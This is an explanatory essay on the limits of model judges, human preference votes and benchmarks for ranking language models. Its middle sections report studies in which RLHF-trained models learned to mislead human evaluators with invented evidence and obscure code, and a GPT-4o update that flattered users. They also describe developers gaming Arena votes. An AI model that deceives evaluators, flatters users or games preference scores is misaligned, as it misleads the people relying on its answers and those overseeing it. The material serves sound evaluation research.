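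A judge can reverse the order of two models that are both better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by whether they agree with it. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets ten right and B gets five. The judge marks these correct answers as wrong, so A scores 90 and B scores 95, although A has 90 correct answers and B has 85.

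In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal happens whenever the models being judged are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. They also show that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to ten points in either direction. Without further information, its scores can't reliably rank two models less than 20 points apart.

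Expert grades on a small sample of answers can be used to remove the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check 500 other answers from the same model and pass 91%, while the judge passes 81% of those 500. The judge's pass rate on the sample was ten points too low, so the evaluator adds ten points to 80% and estimates that 90% of the model's answers are correct.

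The corrected estimate is right on average, but the accuracy of any one estimate depends on how well the 500 answers represent the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, the judge can replace at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge also gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge would flag all 100 real errors, and its own mistakes would all be false alarms. Half of the 200 flagged answers would then be correct, so an expert would have to check each one.

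The judge's verdicts reduce the number of expert labels needed because they leave less uncertainty on average. Without the judge, the variance of a single expert label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With its verdicts, the variance is zero for the 800 unflagged answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 200 flagged ones, an average of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the evaluator needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many. About 560 expert labels plus unlimited judging give the same precision as 1,000 expert labels alone.

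How the judge errs makes a large difference:

| Judge's 100 mistakes on 1,000 answers | Errors detected | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 100 of 100 | 560 |
| 90 false alarms and 10 missed errors | 90 of 100 | 610 |
| 100 missed errors | 0 of 100 | 1,000 |

All three judges agree with the experts 90% of the time. If the model and the judge are both right 99% of the time, the best possible saving gets very close to one half.

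In general, experts must supply at least a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the original number of labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half under their condition, so experts must supply at least half the labels. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, experts might need to supply only a quarter of them.

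A reference answer can make a judge more accurate than the model it grades. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* got 11.7% of its verdicts wrong, while GPT-4o got 28% of its answers wrong. Applying the formula to the paper's results gives a possible saving of about 57%.

In Dorner and colleagues' own tests, model judges mostly stayed below the limit of saving half of the labels. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the best judges exceeded it only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert voters, the saving never reached half.

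The theorem assumes that experts check a random sample. In the example with 100 false alarms, an evaluator who already knew that the judge missed nothing could have experts check only the flagged answers, and about 110 labels would be enough. But finding out that the judge misses nothing also requires labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct passes and false passes into the estimate, which works only if those rates are known well enough for the model under test.

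The same limit applies to human graders. If crowdworkers' verdicts are right less often than a model's answers, their labels are worth little compared with experts' labels, even after correction.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Model judges often prefer answers that they or closely related models wrote, but sometimes those answers are better, so showing bias requires an independent check of the answers. GPT-4o answered 68% of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions correctly, compared with 52% for the next best model, so a perfect grader would also have favoured GPT-4o. On the mathematics and reasoning questions, GPT-4o came third with 75%, behind Llama 3.3 70B with 85%, so a preference for its own answers there would have been a mistake.

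Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more incorrect answers when the answers were their own. This may reflect favouritism, but it could also arise because judges miss errors on questions they can't solve. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, whereas other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can solve, so it would catch more of their errors even without favouring its own work. Consistent with this, a human-written reference answer narrowed the difference.

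Tan and colleagues found a similar effect when they rebuilt their test with answer pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. GPT-4o scored 57% on its own pairs and 54% on Sonnet's. Each judge therefore did worse than the other on the pairs it had written. Favouritism can't explain this, because both answers in a pair came from the same model. The pairs come from questions that their writer answers unreliably, so they are especially hard for that writer to judge.

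Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own family of models. They compared how often a judge chose those answers with how often the annotators and unrelated judges did. The comparison with the annotators accounts for differences in quality that people can see, and the comparison with unrelated judges accounts for preferences that models share, such as a liking for long answers. In nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related model, the judge still favoured the related model.

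The effect was strongest for overall quality and how natural the answers sounded. This suggests that judges favour a familiar style, though annotators may also have missed some real strengths. The other three combinations showed no such preference, so evaluators have to check each judge for it.

Using a panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers, a majority vote is wrong on only about 10% when their mistakes are unrelated, but on 20% when they all make the same mistakes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9%, slightly below the best judge's 49.4%. Shared mistakes could explain that, but so could the weaker judges outvoting the best one.

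Asking a judge to explain its verdict doesn't reliably expose its mistakes either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give explanations that fitted their verdicts even when the annotators disagreed with them, and that asking for explanations didn't consistently improve agreement.

### Why agreement with voters is weak evidence

Developers often validate a model judge by showing that it agrees with people's votes, but a judge can agree with voters because it misses the same errors. For example, GPT-4's ratings of the Berkeley imitation models revealed their weak knowledge no better than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

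A worse judge can even agree with voters more often than a better one does. In the earlier example, two models are right on 90% and 70% of prompts, and exactly one of them is right on 34%. Suppose that voters notice 30% of errors and otherwise all choose the same way on style, which is unrelated to correctness. A judge that shares their taste but never notices an error agrees with them on about 95% of prompts, because it differs from them only on half of the 10% where they noticed an error.

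A second judge has the same taste but catches every error. Voters missed an error on 24% of prompts, and this judge disagrees with them on half of those, so it agrees with them on only 88% of all prompts. A developer who chose the judge that best matched the votes would pick the one that can't detect errors. The judge that catches errors would match the votes better than the other judge only if voters noticed more than half of the errors.

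Training a judge on people's choices carries the same risk, since the judge inherits biases and inconsistencies in the labels, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out. The judge may also exaggerate them. In a sample of the data used to train four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54% of the time. In the researchers' controlled pairs, which matched an answer with added jargon against a plainer version, the reward models' choice differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

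## What happens when models are trained to win preferences

Developers use preference judgements to train models as well as to rank them. In preference optimisation, they train a model to give answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, choose more often. Votes and benchmarks that agreed well before this training may agree less after it, because a model can win more votes without getting more answers right.

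### When style is the cheaper route

In the earlier example, model A answers 90% of prompts correctly, model B answers 70% correctly, and voters notice 30% of errors. Suppose B's developer trains it on votes, and this changes only its style. The table shows what happens as B wins more of the votes that aren't decided by a noticed error.

| B's share of votes decided by style | A's win rate | A's rating lead |
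|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 21 |
| 53.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −42 |
| 70% | 35% | −107 |
| 80% | 26% | −181 |

The developer could instead try to make B more accurate. Raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% would cut A's lead from 21 points to 10, but so would raising B's share of the style votes from 50% to 51.7%. If voters noticed every error, the same improvement in accuracy would gain B about 35 points, and B would need 57.6% of the style votes to gain as much from style. A small gain in style is probably easy to get. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that making an answer roughly three times as long is enough to win 60% of votes against an equally accurate one.

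This can weaken the correlation across a whole leaderboard. In the earlier formula, the correlation is 0.93 when capability varies by 100 rating points and everything else voters respond to varies by 40. If some developers train hard for style and others don't, the 40 might grow to 100, which would lower the correlation to 0.71 even if voters and capabilities stayed the same. If every developer gained equally from style, the order would not change.

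### Training that made errors harder to spot

Training might also lower the detection rate by teaching a model to make its mistakes less visible. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test (34 on average).

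For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

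Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
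|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point fall for the model trained with Arena votes. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

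The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators rejected 53% of wrong answers before training and 30% after. In the earlier example, if the share of B's errors that voters noticed fell from 53% to 30% while the share for A stayed at 53%, A's lead would shrink from 37 points to 15, even if style favoured neither model.

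The evaluators didn't make less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading questions, and spent slightly longer on its programs than on those from before training (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which revealed that it was wrong. Afterwards it stuck to its choice and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, an evaluator quickly saw that a clearly laid out program from before training had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed all three tests the evaluator wrote, but only 33% of the full test suite, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

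As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and the models misled evaluators far less often.

### Problems with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) reports that the training program cut each story off so early that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were not given the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not judge whether its answers were correct. When they re-ran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

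They then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training with a reward model based on general human preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result may therefore depend on the older model.

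Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention that aim and presented the setup as standard practice.

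The two results are consistent if training reinforces whatever earns the most reward. A reward model without access to the story has a detection rate near zero, so it can only reward persuasive arguments. When the reward model had access to the story, correct answers earned more reward, and the trained model learned to give them. The risk for developers who train on votes is therefore greatest on tasks where voters can't check the answer.

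Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's wrong answers would also be harder to spot. The programming result is better supported. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

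*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. But in a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, and more often misled with literally true statements.

### Ten models retrained on their own votes

The second stage of *RSI Arena*, held from 10 to 13 October 2026, tested what happens when developers train on real votes. Huang and colleagues gave each of the ten agents the records of 213 to 276 comparisons involving the model it had trained in the first stage. The records showed the questions, both answers and the vote, but not the opponent's name. Each agent had 72 hours, 500 hours of processor time and $150 for calls to its own frontier model.

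The retrained models were then put to a new blind vote. They were not compared directly with their earlier versions, so Huang and colleagues measured progress by each model's rating gap to NVIDIA's assistant, which was included in both rounds. With style control, eight of the ten models narrowed that gap, and the median gain was 28 points. On the benchmarks, the median change was only 2% of the difference between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant.

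The changes in preference and benchmark performance were unrelated across the ten models, with a rank correlation of −0.19. Four of the models show how varied the results were:

| Agent that trained the model | Gain on NVIDIA's assistant in rating points | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 172 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | 98 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
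| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 68 | −18 | Longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | +11 | 519 → 305 |

The agents had good reason to try longer answers, since the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes in the first stage. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and rewrote its instructions and training examples to make answers longer. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

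However, the 172 points remain after style control, so they aren't simply a reward for padding. Without style control, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained about 305 points on NVIDIA's assistant. The model's first version had often written very short answers, with a fifth under 150 characters, and many visitors had asked for analysis or an explanation. A fuller answer to such a request is probably better, even if the model has gained no knowledge. Agents also used the records to fix incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals, which users would want fixed whether or not it raised a benchmark score.

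The 98-point gain at constant length has other possible explanations. Step 5 Preview joined the first stage 53 hours late and couldn't submit its best model because it had cancelled the job training it. Some of its later progress may have come from having another chance. No agent retrained its model without votes, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra time.

The benchmark changes were small and roughly what one would expect from training on chat votes. In points of the distance to NVIDIA's assistant, the median score rose by four to six on tests of conversation and following instructions, and fell by two to four on tests of knowledge and scientific programming. The 18-point fall was mostly due to the formatting problem described earlier, but the same model also began giving much more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6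 to 24.5.

Across the ten models, the correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled rating was 0.72 in the first stage and 0.30 in the second. The voting model predicts this weakening, but with ten models a drop of that size could easily be chance. The correlation of −0.19 between the changes is equally uncertain, with plausible values from about −0.7 to 0.5. Most of the individual gains are also within the margin of error. Every gap is measured against the same reference model, NVIDIA's assistant, so if its second-stage rating were too low by chance, all ten models would look better at once.

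### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Commercial developers have also tuned models for Arena's voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison notes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the announcement credited this score to an "experimental chat version", which wasn't the model people could download.

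The released version ranked 32nd when Arena then tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its own rules.

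The released model still did reasonably well on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis scored it at 49 on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3. Small differences in rating can mean large differences in rank, and The Decoder points out that some older models ranked above widely used Claude models on Arena. The released version is therefore probably more capable than 32nd place suggests, and second place may have overstated the other version's ability.

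Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, still far above the released version, so those two factors explained little of the difference. Tone and emoji, which Arena's style control didn't yet cover, may explain more, and the experimental version may also have been better at conversation. Benchmark scores for both versions would show whether the tuning had also changed the model's ability. Meta denied training on test sets and blamed early reports of uneven quality on faulty setups by the companies hosting the model.

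### Picking the winner from many private tests

A developer can also optimise for votes without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. It also found ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study because they thought those models were appearing too rarely.

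Choosing the best of many versions has two effects, which people arguing over the paper often confuse. The first is that luck inflates the published score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If a developer tested 27 identical copies this precisely and published only the best score, it would overstate the model's score by about 21 points on average.

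LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the effect disappears as new votes come in, which is right, because a copy that scored well by luck won't keep doing so. It also says that the much larger gains simulated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. That paper reports the gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

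The second effect lasts however many new votes arrive. If the true voter ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best version will be about 40 points above the average. Arena responds that helping developers find their best model is "a good thing". That is true if the versions differ in how well they answer, but if they differ mostly in style, the developer is selecting for style. The developer can't tell which is happening from the votes of people who miss most errors.

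Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as Arena's systems can handle, and that it has published this policy since March 2024. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for a lucky score, but not for the choice of a version whose style wins votes. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asks for a more useful disclosure, a note beside each leading model giving the number of versions its developer tested and their scores.

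### Access to voters' prompts

Developers whose models appear often on Arena also learn more about what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. Arena objected that open models had a 40.9% share. Adding the 8.9% that the paper lists separately for fully open-source models brings its figure to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's.

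Past prompts help because visitors repeat some of them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

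| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points by the Bradley–Terry formula, while its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell slightly. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to Arena. Arena replies that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the site itself.

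That objection is fair. MMLU is also a narrow check, because it mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which a short round of further training would hardly change. The model may really have become better at the kinds of request Arena's visitors make. The experiment still shows that a developer can greatly improve a preference score while the score on a knowledge test stays flat, so a higher preference score alone is poor evidence that a new version knows more.

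### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

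In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much the thumbs signal contributed on its own.

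*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses sycophancy mathematically, defining it as the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief implied by the prompt, and varies how strongly training favours highly rewarded answers. One version draws several answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a model agrees with a user's false belief in 10% of its answers, and the reward model always scores agreement higher, keeping the best of four answers raises the rate of agreement to 34%, and keeping the best of 16 raises it to 81%, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

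OpenAI's tests before launch didn't stop the update. Results generally looked good on its fixed sets of prompts, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly on thumbs ratings was likely to do well in it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

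OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and hold back a model over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when users prefer it in trials.

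## When the benchmark is the one that misleads

When votes and a benchmark disagree, the benchmark may be at fault even though it has an answer key. A model may have seen the test questions in training, the key may be wrong, or the scoring program may fail to parse a correct answer. The benchmark's tasks may also differ from what people ask models to do. In any of these cases, the voters may be right to ignore the difference in scores.

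### Test questions in the training data

Models learn from public text, which can include a benchmark's questions and solutions. A model that has memorised a solution gets credit for it even if it can't solve a similar problem, so its score can rise while people who bring their own questions see no improvement.

Huang and colleagues searched for such leaks in the training data that their ten AI agents had collected. They split each of the 33,787 items in their 20 benchmarks into eight-word sequences and looked for these in 37 million records. They counted an item as present if a single record contained at least half of its sequences.

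No agent had trained on a test set, but the public datasets they used contained some test items, including 189 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If a model that could otherwise answer 60% of the questions had memorised all 189, its score would rise by only about 0.6 points. A leak would have to cover a quarter of the questions to raise that model's score by ten points.

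The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored high on the 2026 AIME, but voters ranked it low. The exam's first problem had appeared word for word, with a worked solution, in a dataset released in 2024. That problem is worth at most 3.3 points, so it can't explain the high score. The researchers found no other AIME problem in the model's data, and the model's correct answers took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning, which doesn't look like recall.

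The search would miss translated or reworded questions, and it didn't cover the text NVIDIA used to pretrain the base model. All ten models shared that text, so a leak there would distort comparisons among them less than comparisons with other companies' models.

### Wrong answer keys

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) counts three faults as errors in a test item: a wrong answer key, a question that nobody can answer as written, and a multiple-choice question with a second correct option. Any of them can make a model lose credit for a good answer.

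Faulty items can be common in a benchmark before a careful check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google test of questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote five closely related versions of each question and kept the 251 sets in which at least three of four people answered the original version correctly. An audit then removed 115 of those sets for ambiguity, variants that changed the task, wrong reference answers or grading problems. The total doesn't show how many had wrong reference answers.

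Selecting questions that models fail can make this problem worse. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so that the test would not be too easy. But a model also appears to fail when it answers correctly and the key is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and that a good model fails 5% of the other 980. It fails 49 questions with correct keys and appears to fail all 20 with wrong keys, so 29% of the selected questions have wrong keys.

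Wrong answer keys have little effect on the comparison when two models are far apart. If 3% of keys are wrong, models that are right 90% and 70% of the time score about 87% and 68%, assuming that neither model's answers match a wrong key. When both models are nearly perfect, wrong keys can reverse their order. A perfect model would score 97%, while a model that was right 98% of the time could score 99% if all its mistakes matched the wrong keys.

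The audit seems to have worked. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed answers marked wrong on the finished test, it considered only about 3% of them possibly correct. Still, 15 of 18 models failed one of the remaining prompts while doing well on its three sister prompts. The researchers had checked that prompt and found it sound. When models from several companies fail the same question, the answer key may be wrong, or the models may share a weakness.

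### Right answers that a program can't read

GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, requires each response to end with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. The model that Step 5 Preview trained left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the low score suggests that the answers weren't read correctly. The same model scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, not far below the 64.3% that NVIDIA's own assistant scored.

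The table shows the three models for which Huang and colleagues counted missing lines. The last column can be calculated from the other two if every answer without the line was marked wrong.

| Agent that trained the model | Answers without the line | GPQA score | Accuracy when the line was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | 1,504 | 2.3% | about 45% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,335 | 10.3% | about 65% |
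| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, before retraining on votes | 80 | 48.3% | 51% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, after retraining on votes | 1,435 | 4.7% | about 50% |

The 65% is probably too high, because that model's reasoning often ended before it reached an answer, and it presumably finished more often on easier questions. The last two rows are more informative. The model's GPQA score fell by 44 points after retraining, yet its accuracy on readable answers hardly changed. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.2% to 61.0%, and its human rating also rose. There is little sign of a collapse in scientific knowledge, though someone who looked only at GPQA would conclude that there had been one and that voters had missed it.

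The missing line is still a fault. A company whose software expects a letter in a fixed place couldn't use this model. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, also fell from 25.0% to 16.3%. But the GPQA score reflects the missing line and hardly measures the model's ability in science.

Format failures can also create false agreement. The models trained by Step 5 Preview and Muse Spark 1.3 came last on GPQA, largely because of missing lines, and they also did badly with voters, who often saw very short or interrupted answers from them. Including these two models raises GPQA's correlation with human ratings from 0.64 (calculated from the published scores) to 0.77, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that voters recognise scientific ability than it first appeared. On MMLU-Pro, where neither model did badly, the correlation across all ten models is only 0.26.

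### The same model in a chatbot

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets their programs send it prompts. Most people use a chatbot instead, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot.

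They used nine benchmarks and asked every question five times. Each question went into a new chat with memory and web search turned off, except that for Gemini they discouraged web search with an instruction. They sent each question to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other, so that a model update couldn't explain a difference between the two.

All seven models did worse in the chatbot, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test that presents a personal dispute and then a version with the moral roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chatbot, meaning it sided with the user in both versions much more often there.

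Some pairs of models changed places:

| Benchmark | Model | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The rank correlation between API and chatbot scores averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores fell between 92% and 96%. As with votes, small score differences are the least likely to hold across both the API and the chatbot.

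Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the chatbots' scores by changing the API's settings. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions made the API's answers less consistent, like the chatbots' answers, but barely changed the accuracy gap. The companies may also run slightly different models in the chatbots and the API, which outsiders can't check.

These results matter most for ratings people give inside a chatbot, such as thumbs-up votes in ChatGPT. Arena's visitors use Arena's own site, so they don't see the companies' chatbots either. The study used benchmark questions, so it doesn't show how the gap affects ordinary conversations.

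### Questions that benchmarks leave out

Ordinary requests also differ from benchmark questions. A language model sorted the English prompts in the Arena data that Fradkin and colleagues analysed by topic. About 38% were requests for information, 19% for writing, 16% for practical guidance, 13% for code and 7% for mathematics. The study's benchmark index combined seven tests, four in mathematics or programming and none in writing. A model's index score could therefore improve a great deal without most visitors having reason to notice.

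In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for subjects missing from benchmarks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a label such as "English Premier League football discussions". They then recorded which features became active as a small Llama model read ten common benchmarks.

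The ten benchmarks did not cover 314 concepts at all, about 1% of the total, including legal concepts and concepts related to how an assistant understands its own role. Keeping professional boundaries in role-play was among the least covered of the remaining concepts. The labels come from software and may be wrong. A missing subject matters to a ranking only if models differ on it, in which case votes could reveal a difference that these benchmarks can't.

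### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one attempt, which can hide how unreliable it is over repeated use. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency on the 136 question families left after the audit, each with four prompts. To pass a family, a model had to answer every prompt correctly four times, which meant 16 right answers in a row.

The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one attempt but passed only 86% of families on average. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass 61% of families. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed every time, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes.

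Requiring consistency can greatly widen a gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on whole families. Refusals accounted for about four points of its shortfall on families.

On this test, a user who asks one question faces an error rate of 2% to 4%, not 14%. The 14% figure matters to someone who gives an assistant the same kind of chore every day and needs it to work every time. A vote on a single pair of answers reveals this unreliability no better than a single benchmark attempt does, but a person's opinion after weeks of use might reflect it.

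The test exaggerates how often models fail everyday requests, because the researchers chose prompts that earlier models had failed. More than half of the prompts include an image, and misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly on one attempt, and nobody tested whether they could do so repeatedly.

Consistency also doesn't fully explain Arena's ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, first and second on Arena, passed more families than Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so this test came closer to Arena's order than the Intelligence Index did. But the margins of error are six to eight points, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the test although no OpenAI model was in Arena's top fifteen.

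### Choosing a model to suit each user

Even a sound benchmark assumes that the same answer is best for everyone. Fradkin and colleagues tested what would happen if a service chose answers to suit each user. They collected ten models' answers to 4,916 Arena prompts and simulated 1,000 users, drawing each user's tastes from preferences they had estimated from real votes. For each user and prompt, a program called a router picked the answer the user should like best.

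A router that chose models based on each user's tastes was predicted to win 65% of comparisons against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average appeal. A router using only the average user's tastes was predicted to win 54%. The personalised router's choices had an average benchmark index of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Users may be getting something valuable that the index misses. A person who wants a short explanation and a person who wants a detailed one can both be right. The router also factored in each answer's accuracy score, and most of the answers had scored well. A model that is worse at competition mathematics may answer a question about houseplants just as accurately, so a lower average index doesn't mean the chosen answers were less accurate.

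Alternatively, the router may be satisfying preferences that have little to do with accuracy. Some of the simulated users give accuracy no weight, so the router would choose a false answer over a correct one for them if the false one had a nicer table. If real voters missed an error in an answer, the estimates also count that answer as one they liked. The 65% is a prediction from those same estimates and hasn't been checked against new votes.

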